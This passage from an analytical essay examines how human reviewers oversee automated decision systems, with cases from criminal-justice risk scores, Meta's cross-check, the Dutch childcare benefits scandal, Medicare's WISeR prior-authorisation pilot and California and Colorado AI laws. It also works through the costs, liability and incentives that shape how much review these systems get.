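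Mercy fits the results better. Judges were also more lenient towards women and towards people without a job, whom they may have pitied for offending out of poverty. The judges saw the risk scores when they diverted young people, so they probably knew the risk. Many judges consider a 20-year-old less to blame than a 40-year-old, which the score doesn't reflect because it measures only the chance of another offence.

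The findings on race are less settled. In the higher-risk group, judges were about three points less likely to divert Black defendants than white defendants with similar scores and guideline sentences. In the low-risk group, the difference was not statistically significant. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019), another version of the paper, emphasizes race more in its abstract, which says that judges followed the lenient recommendations more often for white defendants. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* similarly reports that, in a study by a researcher named Ho, judges offered low-risk Black offenders fewer alternatives to jail than similar white offenders and gave them jail terms about a month longer on average.

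Strict adherence by judges to automated recommendations would not clearly have helped Black defendants in Virginia. In Stevenson and Doleac's simulation, it raised their chance of incarceration by 3.7 percentage points relative to white defendants, though the estimate was smaller and not statistically significant under a less strict definition of adherence.

### Race and overrides in Kentucky and New York

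In an undated set of slides, Albright reports that Kentucky judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk scores. If the recommendations had decided bail automatically, 91.5% of Black and 94.8% of white defendants would have avoided money bail, a gap of 3.3 percentage points. In practice, 36.7% of Black and 46% of white defendants avoided it, a gap of 9.3 points.

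A rule that spares almost everyone money bail leaves little room for a gap, so the other six points do not by themselves show that the judges treated defendants unequally. In relative terms, the rule was more unequal. It would have imposed money bail on 8.5% of Black and 5.2% of white defendants, a ratio of 1.6, whereas the judges imposed it on 63.3% and 54%, a ratio of 1.2. The judges' decisions still burdened far more Black defendants. Comparing defendants with equal scores gives better evidence of unequal treatment, because the result does not depend on where the state put the cut-off.

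Part of the pattern comes from differences between judges. Judges whose caseloads had a ten-point larger share of Black defendants responded 3.8 points less to the recommendations, compared with an average response of 15 points. Differences in the judges' race and experience, local elections and crime rates did not explain this. White defendants who came before these judges would have been worse off too. Albright suggests that a recommendation may protect a judge less from blame in places where more defendants are Black, and calls the evidence for this suggestive.

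None of this appears in the April 2025 version of Albright's paper, which uses race only as a control variable. Researchers often cut results to keep a paper focused, so the omission does not refute the finding. But the evidence for the racial pattern in Kentucky comes from the slides, so the 2025 paper is not a valid citation for it.

New York City offers a larger and more recent comparison. Goh, Rempel and Weill (2025), in *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*, a study from John Jay College, analysed 251,917 release decisions from 2021 to 2023. The city's tool estimates whether a defendant will return to court. In violent felony cases, it recommended release without conditions for 78% of Black and Hispanic defendants and 77% of white defendants. Judges treated the people it had recommended very differently:

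| Violent felony cases in which the tool recommended release | Released without conditions | Bail set |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 26% | 44% |
| Hispanic defendants | 32% | 39% |
| White defendants | 43% | 29% |

The 17-point gap between Black and white defendants falls to nine once Goh and colleagues control for charges, criminal history, housing and other factors. The eight points these factors account for may still be unfair. The tool had already taken criminal history and housing into account, so a judge who held an old warrant against someone was in effect counting it twice. The remaining nine points are not a measure of prejudice, because the data leave out much of what judges hear, including the prosecutor's request, which older research suggests has a strong influence on judges.

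Some of the overrides seem to reflect a dispute about the purpose of bail. New York law requires judges to set the conditions needed to ensure that people return to court, and does not let them detain someone as a danger to the public. Judges followed the release recommendation in 48% of assault cases and only 11% of weapons cases, although research on the tool found that a violent charge does not make people less likely to attend court. Even among violent felony defendants with a perfect score, judges released only 39% without conditions, though 96% of people with that score attend every hearing. Judges who worry about guns may be using bail conditions to protect the public. Lawmakers left this conflict partly unresolved, because since 2022 the law has also required judges to consider a defendant's history of using or possessing firearms.

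How often judges followed a recommendation to release also varied by borough. In nonviolent felony cases, judges in the Bronx followed it 72% of the time, compared with 39–43% in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island. Goh and colleagues cannot tell whether judges looked at the recommendations. If many did not, the figures show how often two separate ways of deciding agreed, and it would be wrong to call the disagreements overrides.

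Following the tool more closely might narrow the racial gap. Anwar and colleagues found smaller racial disparities in detention among judges who followed recommendations more often, though those judges may have differed in other ways. But a stricter rule can itself discriminate. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* tested a machine-learning model on New York data. Although the model had no data on race, its release rate was eight percentage points higher for white defendants than for Black defendants who were equally likely to miss court or reoffend. This was not the city's tool, but the result shows why similar recommendation rates don't rule out discrimination, since one group may deserve a higher rate.

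### Extra review for prominent users

A social network gives hardly anyone a second review, so the company has to choose who gets one, whereas judges decide each case that comes before them. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal revealed details of "cross-check", a Facebook (now Meta) programme that gave certain users extra human review before the company removed their posts. It covered at least 5.8 million accounts in 2020, including those of politicians, celebrities and journalists.

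In December 2022, the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation, published an opinion that Meta had requested. Meta was then making about 100 million attempts a day to enforce its content rules, and the Board pointed out that even 99% accuracy would mean a million mistakes a day. At that volume, extra review is scarce, and the number of mistakes gives people good reason to want it.

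Suppose reviewers could recheck 10,000 removals a day. If they rechecked famous users' posts and the software was wrong about 1% of them, they would correct at most 100 mistakes. If they rechecked posts of a kind that the software got wrong 20% of the time, they could correct up to 2,000. Prioritizing famous users makes sense only if mistakes about them do far more harm or cost the company far more.

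The Board concluded that Meta had built the programme mainly around business concerns, despite describing it as a way to protect human rights. Review took more than five days on average, and posts that broke the rules could stay online in the meantime. In one case the Journal reported, a famous footballer posted intimate images of a woman without her consent, and they stayed up for more than a day. The delay benefited him and harmed her, which is consistent with the third premise about how exceptions work.

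Cross-check also had a legitimate purpose. Some speakers need protection from automated moderation, which removes journalism and evidence of war crimes along with propaganda. Meta had also begun using software to select ordinary users' posts for extra review. The Board recommended giving priority to speech that matters for human rights and listing those speakers separately from business partners.

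In March 2023 Meta agreed to adopt 26 of the Board's 32 recommendations in full or in part, but declined to publicly label the accounts on its lists. The Financial Times reported in January 2025 that the company had also exempted some of its largest advertisers from its usual moderation process. That same month Meta announced a change for all users. Its software would remove a post only at a higher level of confidence that it broke the rules, and the company would generally wait for a user's report before acting on less serious violations. Ordinary users gained some of the protection from mistaken removals that prominent users already had, but targets of abusive posts now have to report more of those posts themselves. This change probably affected more people than the lists did, which supports the objection to the third premise.

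### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the harm came largely from refusing exceptions. The state pays much of the cost of childcare through a benefit, and parents must pay the rest. For years, if a parent could not prove that she had paid her whole share, the tax authority reclaimed the entire benefit.

Suppose a parent received €12,000 in a year, had to contribute €2,000 herself and could prove payment of only €1,800. She was 10% short, so a proportionate recovery might have been €1,200, but under the all-or-nothing approach she had to repay the full €12,000. Officials also refused the usual personal payment plans to parents they labelled as acting with intent or gross negligence, so the families with the largest debts could lose the chance to repay gradually. Tens of thousands of families suffered, and many fell deep into debt.

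From 2013 the authority used a model that scored applications for risk to help choose whom to investigate. Staff checked the applications with high scores, and once they found an error there was little room for leniency. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) says that staff were not told why an application had scored highly. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the model had used whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen as an indicator, and called this discriminatory.

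The scandal was partly about rules and partly about exceptions. Officials and courts long treated full recovery as a requirement of the law. In October 2019 the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, abandoned that reading and held that the authority could take the circumstances into account, although the text of the law had not changed. The apparent lack of exceptions was therefore partly a choice by the people applying the law, who were under political pressure to be hard on fraud.

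The parents also did not compete for exceptions in the way the fourth premise predicts. They lived far apart, and each could easily believe that the problem was her own paperwork. A persistent lawyer, journalists and a few members of parliament made the conflict public, as did a 2017 report by the national ombudsman on 232 families. A parliamentary committee concluded in its December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), that the tax authority, lawmakers and the courts had all failed the parents. The government resigned the following month.

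Parliament had added a hardship clause to the law in 2020, 18 years after Bovens and Zouridis proposed such clauses for automated agencies. For past victims, the government offered each recognised victim at least €30,000. A flat payment gives some parents too much and others too little, but it spares them from proving every loss to the institution that wrongly disbelieved them.

### Mercy, expertise, prejudice or influence

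A strict rule would have stopped Meta from favouring celebrities, but a strict rule also ruined Dutch families. Whether discretion improves on a rule depends on why people use it, and it is often impossible to tell their reasons from outcomes alone. For example, if the young people a judge diverts from prison reoffend more often than the older people she diverts, she may have misjudged their risk, or she may have known it and thought prison too harsh for them.

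Averages can also mislead about prejudice. Suppose a judge releases everyone whose risk of reoffending is 20% or less. Half of the white defendants she releases have a 5% risk and half have a 20% risk, so on average 12.5% of them reoffend. All the Black defendants she releases have an 18% risk, so 18% reoffend. She seems to favour Black defendants, although she applied the same limit to everyone.

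To find out whether a judge applies different risk limits to Black and white defendants, researchers need to estimate how often the riskiest people she releases in each group reoffend. They can do this when cases are randomly assigned, because different judges then see similar defendants. For example, a strict judge might release 60 of 100 defendants, of whom six reoffend, while a more lenient judge releases 70, of whom eight reoffend. If both judges rank defendants alike, two of the ten extra people released reoffended, a rate of 20%. If that rate were 10% for Black defendants and 20% for white ones, the judges would be requiring Black defendants to be lower risk before releasing them. This would be unequal treatment, but researchers could not tell from the rates whether it came from hostility or a mistaken belief about risk.

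Other comparisons can separate the motives more directly.

| Possible reason for an override | What it would look like | A comparison that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Overrides predict outcomes better than the score does | Follow up a random sample of cases, including those left unchanged |
| Mercy | Leniency continues when the reviewer knows the risk | Show the risk estimate to some reviewers and not to others |
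| Prejudice | Similar facts lead to different results for different groups | Give reviewers test files that differ only in the person's name |
| Influence | The result depends on who asked | Hide the requester's identity from some reviewers |

To find out who gains and who loses from overrides, an organisation needs logs that record the system's recommendation and version, the reviewer's change and reason, who requested the change, and which documents the reviewer opened. Written reasons are not enough, because a prejudiced reviewer will not write down the prejudice. The logs should at least show whether overrides make decisions more accurate. The Oversight Board criticised Meta for failing to track this for cross-check.

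The logs must include requests that the organisation refused and some information about people who never asked. An insurer might appear even-handed because it grants 90% of exception requests from hospitals and 90% from patients acting alone. But if hospitals ask on behalf of half their patients, and only one in 20 patients without that help asks, then 45% of the patients with hospital help get an exception, compared with 4.5% of those without it.

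Even with good logs, auditors can learn little about individual reviewers. To reliably detect a nine-point difference like New York's (say, 43% against 34%), researchers would need about 450 comparable cases in each group. Few judges hear that many similar cases in a year, so auditors can usually be more confident about a court than about one judge. Auditors also need data on race or nationality, which the Dutch authority misused to decide whom to suspect. An organisation can reduce the risk of misuse by keeping the data away from the people and software that make the decisions.

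Some discretion can then become part of the rule. If Virginia's legislators agree that young people deserve leniency, they can limit the weight of age in the score, and a 20-year-old's sentence will depend less on which judge hears the case. But they should debate the change first, because copying what officials already do, as US immigration headquarters did with its detention tool in 2014, can build officials' prejudices into the rule.

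## How control over review affects which systems are deployed

An organisation that automates decisions loses part of the saving each time it pays a person to review one. If software saves $20 a decision and a reviewer costs $1 a minute, the organisation keeps $19 after one minute of review, $10 after ten minutes and nothing after twenty.

Cutting review from ten minutes to one therefore saves the deployer $9 a decision. The vendor can gain too, because a deployer that saves $19 a decision will pay more for the software than one that saves $10. The deployer's customers or taxpayers may get some of the savings, and people whose results were right get them sooner. People lose out if their results were wrong and a longer review would have caught the error. Reviewers also lose work, since 1,000 decisions take 167 hours at ten minutes each and 17 hours at one minute.

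### When liability changes the sum

Suppose the software gets 5% of cases wrong, and reviewers catch 10% of the errors when they spend one minute on each case and 60% when they spend ten. (This ignores correct decisions that reviewers wrongly change.) At $1 a minute, the longer review costs another $900 for every 100 decisions and catches another 2.5 errors, which is $360 per extra error caught. If each error costs the affected person $2,000, the longer review prevents another $5,000 of harm.

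The deployer has a financial reason to pay for ten-minute reviews rather than one-minute reviews only if a missed error costs it more than $360. If one wronged person in ten recovers the full $2,000, a missed error costs the deployer $200 on average, and one-minute reviews are cheaper. Ten-minute reviews are cheaper if more than 18% of wronged people recover that much.

An insurer needs a stronger incentive to catch errors, because it keeps the money it would have spent on wrongly refused care unless an appeal succeeds. Catching errors saves the insurer money only if damages or penalties exceed that amount.

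More accurate software weakens the case for long review. At a 1% error rate, each additional error caught costs $1,800. Below 0.9%, the nine extra minutes of review cost more than the harm they prevent, and the money would be better spent reviewing the doubtful files.

These sums also affect which systems an organisation buys. Suppose two systems each save $6 a decision, but one is wrong in 10% of cases and the other in 0.5%. With a minute of review and no liability, both are worth deploying. If a law required ten minutes of review, neither would be worth deploying, including the more accurate one. If the law instead charged the deployer $360 for every missed error, a minute of review plus the expected charges would come to $33.40 a decision for the first system and $2.62 for the second, so only the second would still be worth deploying.

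A reviewer can also be worth far more to a deployer than the errors she catches. Where the law forbids solely automated decisions, a deployer that would save $20 per decision through automation may be able to keep $19 of it by paying $1 for a minute of human approval.

### Green's argument against relying on reviewers

Green thinks many oversight policies give agencies that kind of bargain. His case against them has three premises:

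1. Reviewers generally cannot do what the policies ask of them.
2. The policies make flawed systems acceptable anyway, because they reassure people that somebody is checking.
3. When such a system does harm, the blame falls on front-line staff instead of the vendor or the agency that chose it.

Green concludes that policymakers should stop using human oversight as their main safeguard. Of the 41 policy documents he surveyed, 20 restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasize that staff keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining the term precisely.

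The evidence for the first premise is mixed, since reviewers' accuracy depends heavily on what information they have that the software lacks. For the second, Green has good evidence that officials cite human discretion when defending disputed tools. All ten documents he collected on American criminal-justice and child-welfare risk scores emphasise this discretion. Allegheny County, for instance, argued that its child-welfare tool would cause few unintended harms because staff were willing to use their own judgment. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a tool that predicts rearrest, when sentencing. The court acknowledged that the tool was imperfect and relied on judges to use their discretion.

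These examples don't show that anyone would have abandoned the tools without that defence. The county might have kept its score because it thought the old way of screening calls was worse, and the court might have found another ground for allowing COMPAS. A better test would compare agencies that had to have a reviewer to adopt a tool with agencies that also had to prove the reviewer was effective.

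### Who takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish gave the third premise its best-known name in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with little control takes the blame for a failure and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel went out when the system signaled a valve to close, whether or not the valve had closed. The valve had stuck open, and much of the early blame went to the operators who had trusted the light.

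According to Albright, a Kentucky judge who followed a lenient recommendation could pass some of the blame to the state. The retailer's personnel officer is more exposed to blame, because her employer can avoid legal duties by saying that she made the decision. UnitedHealth likewise says that a doctor makes every denial.

The company may still have to pay the damages. Lokken's estate is suing UnitedHealth and its subsidiary, not the doctors who signed the denials. The third premise is therefore more convincing about discipline and reputation than about damages.

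Wilson and colleagues call the misleading use of a human's presence "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. They note that a proposed EU directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies a reason to claim one. They propose asking what effect the human has on decisions and whether anyone has evidence of it. The retailer could not answer, because its officer has never changed a recommendation and nobody has audited the ones she approved. Wilson and colleagues do not measure how common humanwashing is. They also rely on Green for the claim that oversight fails, so their paper is not independent evidence for his premises.

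### Public approval instead of individual review

Green proposes a two-stage process called "institutional oversight". An agency would first have to write a justification for using an algorithm, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. It would then publish this justification, which the public would have to review and approve before the agency could use the algorithm. An agency could not use a system that violated fundamental rights or was untrustworthy, even with a human reviewer.

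One reply is that some reviewers do help. Green concedes that Allegheny's staff caught many errors, and he does not want agencies to leave decisions to software alone. If the county had removed its screeners because reviewers fail elsewhere, nobody would have been there to question the faulty scores. That is a good reason to test reviewers in each setting, as Green's first stage would require.

The approval stage is harder to defend. The agency would write its own justification, often using test results from a vendor that wants the sale. A city council with no technical staff might approve a long report that none of its members could check, and members who hoped to cut spending might not look hard for faults. A well-informed public can also approve a harsh system because it is harsh. Dutch politicians wanted strict action against benefit fraud for years before the parents' treatment became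 a scandal.

Approval can also go out of date. US immigration headquarters revised its detention tool so often that approval of the first version would have given little assurance about the last. An agency could seek approval for each major version and test its reviewers with planted errors each time. If that cost $50,000 a version and there were four versions a year, it would add $2 per decision for an agency that made 100,000 decisions a year, and $20 for one that made 10,000. The $20 would equal the whole saving in the earlier example.

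### What a contract can settle

The deployer usually employs the reviewers, but a contract with a vendor can limit their work without mentioning them. Suppose a vendor guarantees a retailer a net saving of at least $15 a decision, and the retailer must keep to the plan on which the guarantee is based. If the software saves $20 a decision before review, and review costs $1 a minute, the retailer's reviewer can spend at most five minutes on a file. The retailer's managers might never realise they had agreed to a time limit.

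Other contract terms affect what the reviewer knows about the system. If the vendor keeps the reasons for a score secret, the officer can compare the result with the file but cannot see what produced it. If the vendor may update the software without notice, she may go on trusting it as if it had not changed. A clause that makes the retailer responsible for all final decisions gives the vendor less reason to fix either problem, unless the retailer can refuse to pay or cancel the contract.

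Deployers have some bargaining power before they sign a contract. A large retailer could demand an error log, advance notice of updates and compensation for part of its losses from wrongful dismissals, but a small one may have to accept the vendor's standard terms.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

In one large government programme, the vendor controls both the software and the reviewers. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, had rarely required prior authorisation. On 1 January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began a six-year pilot of it in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, covers 13 kinds of service, including steroid injections for back pain and skin substitutes for wounds.

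One technology company handles the requests in each state. Doctors may treat a patient without asking first, but the same company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it. CMS is the deployer and sets the coverage rules. The company chooses the software, hires the clinicians who review the requests, and decides how many files each clinician gets.

#### How CMS pays the vendors

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out the payment for a refusal of prior authorisation. If *B* is the average that Medicare spends on the service in that area, *d* is the share of such claims that Medicare refused as medically unnecessary in 2025, and *q* is a quality adjustment, the vendor gets

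*B × (1 − d) × 25% × q*

If *B* is $1,000 and *d* is 10%, the vendor earns $225 for a refusal and nothing for an approval. In March 2026, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that is suing CMS for records of the pilot, put the vendors' share at up to 20%, but the guide gives 25%.

The quality adjustment, which depends on measures that include accuracy and speed, is small. The best vendors get the full amount and the worst get 90% of it, or $202.50 instead of $225. A vendor could more than make up for that reduction by refusing 12% more requests, since 1.12 × 0.9 is slightly above 1.

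CMS has other safeguards, which CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists:

- A licensed clinician must review every refusal and confirm that the request fails Medicare's criteria.
- The vendor gets only one payment per patient for a given service, however often the doctor asks again.
- Doctors can resubmit a request without limit, and the vendor bears the cost.
- The vendor gets no payment, or must return it, if the refusal is later reversed.
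- CMS audits decisions, and can withhold payment from a vendor or remove it from the pilot.

Losing payment after a reversal deters the vendor from doubtful refusals less than it seems to. Suppose a clinician's review costs the vendor $20, and half of the refused doctors resubmit or appeal, which costs the vendor $40 each time. Even if every challenge succeeded, the vendor would receive an average of $112.50 per refusal and spend an average of $40, for a gain of $72.50. Only audits, removal from the pilot or a much higher rate of challenge would make doubtful refusals unprofitable on average.

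HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used* quotes CMS's actuary warning of "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible". A WISeR vendor gains less from each refusal than a Medicare Advantage insurer does, but unlike the insurer, it doesn't have to pay for a hospital stay if the patient gets worse.

A flat fee for each request would remove the reward for refusing, but it would also make the fastest possible review the most profitable, as in the calculations at the start of this section. CMS could offset that by basing part of a vendor's pay on the share of planted errors its clinicians catch, or by charging the vendor a penalty for each refusal that an outside auditor finds to be wrong.

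#### Who has to sign a refusal

The signature rule applies to refusals but not to approvals. CMS says in its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* that technology alone cannot refuse a request and that it wants automatic approval wherever possible. Clinicians therefore spend their time on decisions where a mistake would deny a patient care. The rule also makes refusing slower than approving, although $20 of a clinician's time is small compared with $225.

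The clinician has formal authority over every refusal, but in practice her authority depends partly on the vendor that employs her, which forgoes a payment each time she approves a request it could have refused. The guide sets no minimum time for her review. The rule would be stronger if CMS employed the clinicians or published how often they disagreed with the software.

Vendors may use software only to approve requests and pass the rest to clinicians. Cohere Health, the vendor in Texas, says its technology is never used to refuse care, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*. The same article reports that federal and company officials estimate only 62% of requests in Texas were approved at the first attempt. Even by Cohere's account, software selects which requests go to a person whose employer has a financial interest in the decision.

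The vendor also influences which doctors can leave the system. A doctor who makes at least ten requests in an assessment period and has at least 90% of them approved can become exempt from review. CMS bars vendors from raising this threshold above 90%, but a single refusal can determine whether a doctor meets it. A doctor with exactly ten requests reaches 90% with one refusal but falls to 80% with a second. The second refusal might therefore earn the vendor $225 and keep that doctor's future requests in the pilot.

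#### The first months

The records that EFF obtained suggest that CMS had trouble controlling the vendors. EFF reports that two of them refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. Virtix Health, the vendor for Washington state, refused more requests than it approved. One request went unanswered for 83 days, although CMS had told doctors to expect answers within 72 hours.

These counts cannot show how many refusals were wrong. CMS chose services it considered prone to waste and fraud, so a high refusal rate might partly reflect bad requests. New forms and missing documents could also have caused many refusals in the first months.

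Between January and March, CMS wrote to four of the six vendors about backlogs, missing paperwork and, in some cases, patterns of refusals, according to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026) reports that CMS made Virtix submit a plan to correct its missed deadlines.

A regulator can check whether a vendor met a deadline by looking at a timestamp, but it has to reread the file to find a wrongful refusal. If regulators press vendors only on deadlines, review could get worse. A vendor that falls behind can hire more clinicians, approve more requests automatically or spend less time on each refusal, and the last option costs the least.

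About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the vendor for Ohio, told CMS that its software was incomplete and that it had not had time to test it fully. CMS refused to delay the launch, so Innovaccer said it would approve every request until the software was ready, even though it earned nothing from approvals.

The first evidence on patients' care comes from a research letter by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. They compared changes in the six states with changes elsewhere, using 2024 and 2025 as the baseline. According to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026), use of spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to the other states in the first half of 2026, and use of the other services in the pilot fell by 19.5%.

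The researchers found no significant change in services that did not need prior authorisation, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*. The pilot therefore probably caused the fall, perhaps through refusals, delays or doctors who stopped requesting authorisation. Neprash says the researchers cannot yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

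Those figures will omit some of the burden on patients. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old Oklahoma cattle farmer who used to make one trip for each injection. In early 2026 he spent ten hours on the road for one injection because he learned on the first trip that he needed approval and had to return. He counts as a patient who received care, and neither CMS nor the vendor pays for his time.

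How CMS measures success will affect where such systems are used next. Federal law lets it expand a pilot that is expected to cut spending without reducing the quality of care. The fall in use helps CMS meet the spending condition but leaves open whether the pilot reduces quality. According to EFF, a planning document from June 2025 included cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possible additions in later years. In summer 2026, Senate Democrats tried to end the pilot but lost on a party-line vote, TechTarget reports.

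CMS could probably have set stricter terms from the start, such as minimum review times or outside clinicians. The records listed by EFF include applications from 66 companies for six places, so CMS could easily have replaced a vendor that objected. But the six months between announcement and launch left little time to negotiate such terms.

### Bargaining over California's review duties

Legislators can impose such terms on every deployer, which gives employers, vendors and unions a reason to bargain over the wording. In 2025 California's legislature passed SB 7, an earlier "No Robo Bosses Act". The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored it, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it. Governor Newsom vetoed it that October, objecting that its notice requirements would cover even harmless tools. He also wanted to see first how the state's new privacy regulations worked.

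The governor signed SB 947 a year later. Its notice requirement applies to disciplinary decisions that rely primarily on software. This change addresses his published objection, and no bill was likely to become law without his signature, so his influence on it is well documented. Unions obtained a ban on dismissal by software alone and a requirement that a person corroborate the software's output.

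Employers and gig platforms benefited when legislators dropped the independent investigation and the protection for contractors. The published amendments do not show who asked for either change, so attributing them to business lobbying is an inference.

The privacy regulations had changed in a similar way. An earlier draft covered technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions, so it would have applied to many systems with an active reviewer. Businesses objected, Newsom urged the agency to limit the rules, and the agency dropped those words in 2025.

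### Colorado and the federal government

Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by their systems. Deployers would also have had to assess the systems' impact and, where technically feasible, offer an appeal with human review. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to revise it. Technology companies and other businesses pressed for changes, and in August 2025 the legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 2026.

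In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also ordered officials to identify burdensome state laws and attach conditions to some federal grants. The order criticises Colorado's law by name. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so its effect depended on lawsuits and grant conditions, or the threat of them.

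xAI sued Colorado in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case on its side. The department argued that the law's rules on discrimination violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Within weeks, the legislature replaced the law with SB 26-189, which drops the general duty of care and the impact assessments. It keeps human review of individual decisions, to the extent "commercially reasonable".

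The timing suggests that the lawsuit mattered, but Polis and the companies had wanted a different law since 2024, and negotiations over one were already under way when xAI sued. The federal case also concerned discrimination, so it does not readily explain the limit on human review. The limit serves deployers, who would bear the cost of review, but that is weak evidence that they wrote it.

Several requests from the same disputes can be compared with what followed:

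| Who asked | Request | What happened | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| California unions | A ban on dismissal by software alone | Newsom vetoed it in 2025 and signed a narrower version in 2026 | Strong, since they sponsored the 2025 bill |
| California businesses | Narrower privacy rules | The agency dropped "substantially facilitates" | Fairly strong, though Newsom pressed for narrower rules too |
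| xAI and the Justice Department | An end to Colorado's 2024 rules on discrimination | The legislature replaced the law | Suggestive, because talks had begun earlier |
| US Chamber of Commerce | At least 12 months between Colorado's final rules and the start of the duties | The duties still start on 1 January 2027 | None, since the request failed |
| Public Law Project | Keep the UK's general limit on automated decisions | Parliament kept it only for special-category data | None for the wider limit |
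| EFF | Records of the WISeR pilot | CMS began to release them | Strong, since it released them in response to the lawsuit |

A law can also match a request that did not influence it. Colorado's Act already excluded low-stakes routine decisions when CCIA, a technology trade association, objected to reviewing them, so CCIA's comments cannot have caused the exclusion.

EFF obtained the records it sought. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) calls for stronger legal limits on governments' use of automated decisions, but CMS still plans to expand the pilot.

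Colorado's replacement law kept human review, the safeguard that is easiest for businesses to accept. If a deployer makes 100,000 decisions a year, 1% of people request a review and each review costs $100, the duty costs $1 a decision, and the system stays in use whatever the reviewers find. The impact assessments required by the 2024 law could have led deployers to abandon a system. That law still met only part of Green's proposal, because deployers would have carried out the assessments themselves and needed nobody's approval to deploy.
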